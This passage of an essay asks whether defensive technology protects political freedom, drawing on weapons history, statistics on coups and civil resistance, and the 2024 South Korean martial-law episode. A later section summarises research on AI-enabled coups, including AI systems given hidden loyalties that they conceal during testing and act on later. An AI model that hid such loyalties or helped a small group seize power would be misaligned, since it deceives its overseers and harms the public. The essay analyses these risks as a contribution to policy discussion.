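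People have also expected too much of cheap weapons before. The National Interest's *Three Arguments Against the Democratization of Destruction* notes that someone has predicted the end of the state's monopoly on force with nearly every new generation of weapons, including after the first atomic bombs and after September 11, 2001. The article advises anyone making this prediction again to explain why it will come true when the earlier ones did not.

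### Threatening a ruler who has better armor

The theory has reappeared in a discussion of *The technology of liberalism*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge that shares much of Buterin's program. It argues for technologies that protect people's freedom, because AI could give a small elite enormous power. Its history of weapons follows *Anarchy as Architect*, a paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so a small military elite could rule everyone else. Iron made larger armies useful, which forced rulers to depend on more people. Armored knights concentrated power again, and firearms spread it. (Turchin's group found that iron weapons went with larger and more hierarchical states, which is hard to square with this unless rulers can depend on more people and still rule them more firmly.)

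The first commenter on the essay agrees that dispersing military power made people free, but thinks only offensive power counts. The commenter attributes democracy to how easy it is to teach a peasant to shoot a knight, and argues that being economically useful doesn't protect people, since a slave in a diamond mine can be very productive. The commenter adds that defensive technology can shelter abuse. For example, someone could torture simulated people inside a computer that uses homomorphic encryption, which keeps data encrypted during computation, and nobody outside could discover the crime.

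A later comment in the same discussion makes the best argument, which is that the strong can nearly always hurt the weak somehow, so what matters is whether they can do it with impunity, and that depends on how well they can protect themselves. Suppose a lord could take 10 from a village, but the villagers could do 12 worth of damage to him in return, so he leaves them alone. A new technology then improves everyone's defenses, so the lord can take only 5 and the villagers can do only 3 worth of damage. He starts raiding, and the villagers lose 5 a year even though their defenses are twice as good.

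If only the villagers had received the technology, taking 5 would have cost the lord 12, and the villagers would have been safer than before. As with the entrenchment objection, the result depends on who gets the defenses. The example is also a reason to worry about technologies that everybody gets, such as body armor, because they can protect the person giving orders from retaliation.

The commenter is less convincing in arguing that encryption fails because a stronger opponent can beat the password out of you. A secret police force with 1,000 interrogators who each question one person a day can reach only 1,000 people daily, whereas a computer could scan millions of unencrypted messages in the same time. Encryption can therefore protect most members of a large movement even if it can't save the best-known leader. The commenter's doubt that ordinary people can hide their use of such tools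 is a stronger point, although it matters less when nearly everyone uses them.

Spreading the power to attack is also dangerous. Another reply is that armed peasants lead to civil and guerrilla war, as in Somalia and Afghanistan. Orwell himself thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralized police state, but might also have returned the world to barbarism. That is close to Bostrom's case of the easy nuclear weapon. Rifles are more limited, because one person with a rifle cannot destroy a city.

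### Price and balance together

Orwell's rule is about the price of weapons, while Buterin's claim is about the balance between attack and defense. A cheap weapon can favor either side, and so can an expensive one.

| | Attack favored | Defense favored |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap weapons | Muskets in revolutionary France: common men gain political rights, then a general takes power and conquers much of Europe | Rifles in the Boer republics: farmers hold off an empire for a time, while their Black subjects have no vote |
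| Expensive weapons | British bombers over Iraq in the 1920s: a distant government punishes villages that cannot hit back | Atomic weapons in the Soviet Union: no foreign army can conquer the country, but the government falls from within |

The cheap weapons helped the people who carried them, but the political gains often didn't extend to anyone else. In December 1899, Boer farmers with magazine rifles defeated three British forces in one week, partly by firing from trenches. Britain needed more than two years and some 450,000 soldiers from across its empire to win. Though weaker than Britain, the Boers had power over Black people in their own republics. The constitution of the Transvaal, one of the two Boer republics, ruled out equality between Black and white people in church or state, and the republic restricted Black people's access to guns.

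France fits awkwardly in its place in the table, because armies had used much the same flintlock musket in the slow sieges of the eighteenth century, when defense was strong. The main change was that after 1792 the revolutionary government could recruit hundreds of thousands of men, accept heavy losses and keep attacking. As Fearon's example of the tank showed, a weapon doesn't determine the offense-defense balance on its own, so the table is better for sorting cases than for predicting new ones.

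A weapon that favors defense on the battlefield can also help conquerors. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army waited behind a low barrier while its opponents charged into rifles, artillery and Maxim guns, an early type of machine gun. More than 10,000 attackers and fewer than 50 defenders died. *Is liberal democracy’s stability conditioned on historical conditions that no longer obtain?* uses the Maxim gun to explain why colonial officials could ignore their own unpopularity. Britain was the invader, but once its army was in Sudan, the Sudanese had to attack to remove it, and the gun favored the side that was holding its position.

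Atomic weapons are the case closest to Orwell's own fears. He expected them to produce two or three huge states that could not conquer one another and whose subjects could no longer revolt, and he thought this arrangement might be as stable as the slave empires of antiquity. His prediction combines his rule about expensive weapons with an early form of the entrenchment objection. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and had tens of thousands of warheads in 1991. That August, hardliners tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was resisting. The coup collapsed in three days, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved. The warheads had no effect on the outcome because nobody was trying to invade.

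### Armies that need many people

Andreski's theory can explain freedom without relying on rebellion. His military participation ratio is the share of a population that a state uses in war. In 1954 he argued that inequality tends to be lower where the ratio is high, because rulers must offer something to the people they need as soldiers. A king who can win with 1 percent of the population can pay them by taxing everyone else, but if he needs 10 percent, many of the people he would like to tax are also his troops.

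Athens's most important weapon was the trireme, a warship that rammed enemy ships. Orwell's rule would count it as tyrannical because it was expensive to build and good for attack. But each trireme needed about 170 rowers, many of them poor citizens, and a commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that this helped the poor gain power. An Athenian critic of democracy, known as the Old Oligarch, made the same argument in the fifth century BCE. He disliked rule by the poor but admitted that they deserved more power than the rich because they rowed the ships. The number of people needed to use the trireme probably mattered more than its price.

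Pfitzner (2026), in *Liberalism as a Military Technology*, writes that the Prussian reformers saw a more inclusive society as a source of military strength and as the core of Napoleon's success. On this view, a state that excludes people loses their talent and their willingness to fight. After Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806, the reformers ended hereditary serfdom, and in 1814 Prussia made military service universal for men.

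Prussian soldiers got much less political power than the theory would suggest. King Frederick William III promised a constitution in 1815 and never granted it. After the revolution of 1848, Prussia introduced voting for a parliament but divided voters into three classes by how much tax they paid, so the richest 5 percent or so had as much weight as the poorest 80 percent. Britain fits the theory better. In 1918, after four years of mass warfare, it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to many women over 30, and to men as young as 19 who had served. Prussia would not have surprised Andreski much, since he also considered how strictly an army subordinates its members, and thought a state could use most of its people in war while giving them little freedom.

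A high participation ratio gives people two kinds of power. They have weapons and training that they could turn on the government, and they can also refuse to fight. According to Roman tradition, plebeian soldiers refused to fight in 494 BCE, when enemies were threatening the city. They walked out to a nearby hill and stayed there until the patricians agreed to let them elect tribunes to protect them. The story may be partly legend, but in it the plebeians won this concession by withholding military service the patricians needed, without attacking anyone.

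### How authoritarian rulers lose power

If checking a ruler required the power to attack, armed revolts should have brought down many rulers. The political scientist Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts how 303 authoritarian leaders after the Second World War lost power by means their constitutions didn't provide for. The last column gives an assessment of how much protection better defensive technology could have given them.

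| How the ruler lost power | Leaders | Share | Effect of better defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% | Small, since the plotters are already inside |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% | Large only while the ruler's forces obey |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% | Small, unless they make protests easier to ignore |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% | Large, through guards, armor and drone defenses |
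| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | Large, through border and air defenses |

Border and air defenses would therefore have affected about one in twenty of these exits. If perfect protection against assassins had saved another twenty rulers, 267 of the 303 would still have fallen. This counts against the simplest form of the entrenchment objection, at least for the past, since border defenses do little to stop a ruler's own generals.

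The count may still underestimate the effect of defenses, because it omits cases where a ruler behaves better for fear of an invasion that never comes. Foreign governments have also helped with coups, as Britain and the United States did in Iran in 1953. The table also omits rulers who died in office or stepped down under the rules. Coups, the most common way for dictators to lose power, often replace one authoritarian ruler with another, so they may do little for anybody's freedom. Uprisings and pressure to democratize, the exits most likely to involve the public, account for only 62 cases, or about a fifth.

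In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 large campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. The nonviolent campaigns attracted over 200,000 people on average, about four times as many as the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think size helps partly because soldiers and police are more likely to change sides when the crowd includes people they know.

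The rival theory predicts the opposite, since a campaign with guns can hurt the ruler more. But the violent campaigns may have started with worse chances, if people take up arms mainly against governments that have already crushed peaceful protest. Many campaigns that count as nonviolent also had rioters on their fringes, and some rulers may have given way partly because they feared something worse. The figures therefore leave open whether weapons sometimes help, but they do show that people have often removed governments without being able to defeat them in battle.

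Both nonviolent and violent campaigns have become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that since 2010 fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 percent of violent ones had succeeded. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns had also fallen, from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent. Chenoweth thinks governments have become better at countering these campaigns, while movements have relied too much on street protests and on social media, which governments can monitor. Encrypted messaging could make monitoring harder, but it can't by itself bring more people into the street.

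Fearon and Laitin's study, which linked mountains to civil war, also shows that a population that can resist but can't easily win may end up in a long war, since 500 to 2,000 guerrillas can keep one going for years. Poor countries are more likely to have such wars, probably because their governments have weak armies and police. After accounting for income, countries with fewer civil liberties aren't clearly more likely to have such wars. Rough terrain therefore seems to help rebels mainly against weak governments, and to give less help to people living under a strong and cruel government, who need it most.

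### Why one refusal may not be enough

A ruler's commanders can all be willing to desert and still obey, because each is afraid of being the only one to desert. Suppose a ruler orders ten commanders to fire on a crowd. One will refuse whatever the others do. Another will refuse once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who will refuse once the other nine have. The first refusal sets off the rest, leaving the ruler without an army.

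Suppose the ruler replaces only the commander who was waiting for a single refusal with someone who will always obey. The first commander still refuses, but the next is waiting for two refusals and sees one, so nine of the ten units fire. If two commanders had been willing to refuse on their own, the one waiting for two refusals would have joined them, the others would have followed in turn, and nine would have refused. Rulers therefore benefit a great deal from replacing a few key people and from keeping the others from hearing about a refusal.

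Something like both outcomes happened in 1989. In May, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government arrested him and sent other commanders, and in early June soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. In Leipzig on October 9, about 70,000 people marched past East German security forces that had orders to be ready for violence, but local commanders held back. A month later, an official in East Berlin mistakenly announced that the border would open immediately. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at one crossing, couldn't get clear instructions and let the crowd through.

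Rulers have long looked for soldiers who would not hesitate to use force against the public. A footnote in *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* describes the strategy of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy, for instance, has recruited many Sunni foreigners to police a largely Shia population. But foreign guards still want wages, talk to one another and can lose their nerve.

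### Soldiers and officials that can't refuse

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin feared that robots would remove this limit. He notes that humans who could say no have prevented nuclear wars, opened the Berlin Wall and saved lives during the Holocaust. With a robot army, he writes, a dictator could get drunk and angry in the evening and send an invasion fleet across the border before midnight. He also feared that officials would matter less. OpenAI then served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and he worried that the same kind of technology would let an elite of 500, or a board of five, control a country.

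Replacing soldiers with machines would also change the calculation for the ten commanders, since a machine's obedience doesn't depend on what other units do. A ruler might only have to replace enough units to keep refusals from spreading, not the whole army. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* adds that a state's ability to produce weapons may stop depending on its popularity, and that finding and killing dissenters may become fairly cheap. Mass protests would then be easier to ignore, although an individual hacker or saboteur might still do serious damage. That would reverse the pattern of the past century, in which large peaceful crowds had more influence than a few people with the power to attack.

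Military planners have reasons to move in this direction even if nobody wants a dictatorship. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will compare human operators with faster and possibly cheaper systems, and that keeping the humans may come to look irresponsible. Civilian defenses could create a similar dependence. The paper's example is an AI system that monitors hospital reports and wastewater for signs of an outbreak, the kind of early warning Buterin wants. If it replaces the officials who did this work, there may be nobody left who can check its alarms.

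*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could use AI to take power. A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems personally loyal to him. Someone who builds the systems could give them a loyalty that they would hide during testing and act on later. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover. In the extreme case, one person could have millions of superintelligent systems helping him seize power (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). AI companies already decide which organizations get their best cyber models, though this is very different from using the models to overthrow a government.

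These dangers don't all favor the sitting ruler. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says automated armies could make coups more likely, whether by foreign enemies, the companies that build the systems or sitting leaders. A cyberattack would be especially attractive to an enemy because it could hand over control of the army instead of just disabling it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls such sudden takeovers "snap coups" and doubts that the state winning an AI race could count on staying stable. A dictator who replaced his guards with machines would no longer have to worry about guards changing sides, but he would have to trust every engineer who could alter the machines' software.

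Coups could therefore remain common, or become more common, while uprisings become less likely to succeed. Insiders and foreign hackers could still remove a ruler, but the public would lose most of the influence it gets from soldiers who won't shoot. Secure software would make a snap coup harder, and it might be the first defensive technology to protect a dictator against the largest category in Svolik's table. A democracy would need it just as much, because it could keep a rogue general from taking over the army.

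One possible solution is to build military AI that can refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want it to obey the law instead of any one person. They also want independent teams to check it for hidden loyalties, and control to be spread widely enough that no small group can order a coup. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* raises the harder problem of whether an AI system in charge of dangerous weapons can leave room for humans to disobey. A system that refuses too easily could fail in a real war, and an enemy might learn to trigger the refusals. A government could also change the law first, though having to do so openly would at least give people some warning.

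### Robots and the need for consent

Commenters on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disagree about whether robots would make popular consent unnecessary. One argues that the hard part of an occupation is getting people to accept the government, because a hostile population can shut down most of a modern economy, and that robots are no better than riflemen at persuading people. Another replies that a government may stop needing the population if robots can guard mines and factories and make more robots. The first commenter answers that no practical number of robots could protect a mine from truly hostile neighbors unless the government was willing to kill or expel them all.

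The disagreement depends partly on that willingness and partly on how much of the economy still needs workers. Suppose workers produce 90 percent of a country's income and go on strike in protest. The government has to bargain because the strike stops nearly all of that income. If automated mines and factories produce 80 percent, the same strike stops only 20 percent, and the government could wait for the strikers to run out of food. Some oil states are already in a similar position. They get most of their revenue from wells that need few workers, and many of their rulers have governed without collecting much tax.

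For this to matter, the economy and the army would have to be much more automated than they are now, though not fully automated. Until then, ordinary workers, clerks and soldiers can still threaten a government by refusing to cooperate. A defensive technology that makes it easier for them to organize, such as encrypted messaging, would strengthen the public without giving anyone a new weapon.

### What a president can do without robots

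The emphasis on robot armies may be misplaced. The leaders of the United States and China already command armies, police and intelligence agencies, and neither would need a new weapon to start taking more power. An emergency would make this easier, because people expect a head of government to act quickly in one, and rapid progress in AI might look like an emergency for several years. A leader could take control of the most advanced systems to keep them from foreign enemies or the companies that built them, and most officials would probably agree that somebody should take control.

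Modern leaders have often taken power in steps that looked legal. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, letting Hitler's government make laws without parliament, although the Nazis had already arrested or driven out the Communist members. Vladimir Putin and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan both came to office through elections and then weakened the courts and the press over many years. In such cases, most officials never receive an order that is plainly criminal. Each has to decide whether refusing a doubtful order is worth losing a job, and obeying is usually safer.

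Courts and elections may also be too slow if AI progress gives a leader a decisive advantage within a year. A judge can take months to rule that an order was illegal, and an election may be two years away. The leader might also become more afraid to leave office, because a successor would inherit the same powers and could use them against him.

South Korea shows that people can still stop such an attempt, and how much the outcome depends on them. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly, and a special forces commander later testified that he hadn't carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. The 190 members who got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Protesters and lawmakers didn't overpower the soldiers, who had the weapons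 and could have cleared the chamber.

Machines that obeyed the president might have cleared South Korea's National Assembly before it voted to lift martial law. The two concerns are therefore connected. A leader could begin to take control through ordinary executive power, and AI could remove the kind of hesitation among soldiers that stopped Yoon. AI could then make the result much harder to undo, even if the leader had never thought of himself as planning a coup.

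Most of the technologies in d/acc would have done little for South Korea that night. Air filters, vaccines and hardened operating systems don't help a soldier decide whether an order is legal. Phones did help. Lawmakers and citizens used them to spread the news and get to the Assembly. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, livestreamed himself climbing over its fence, and the soldiers could see that thousands of people were watching.
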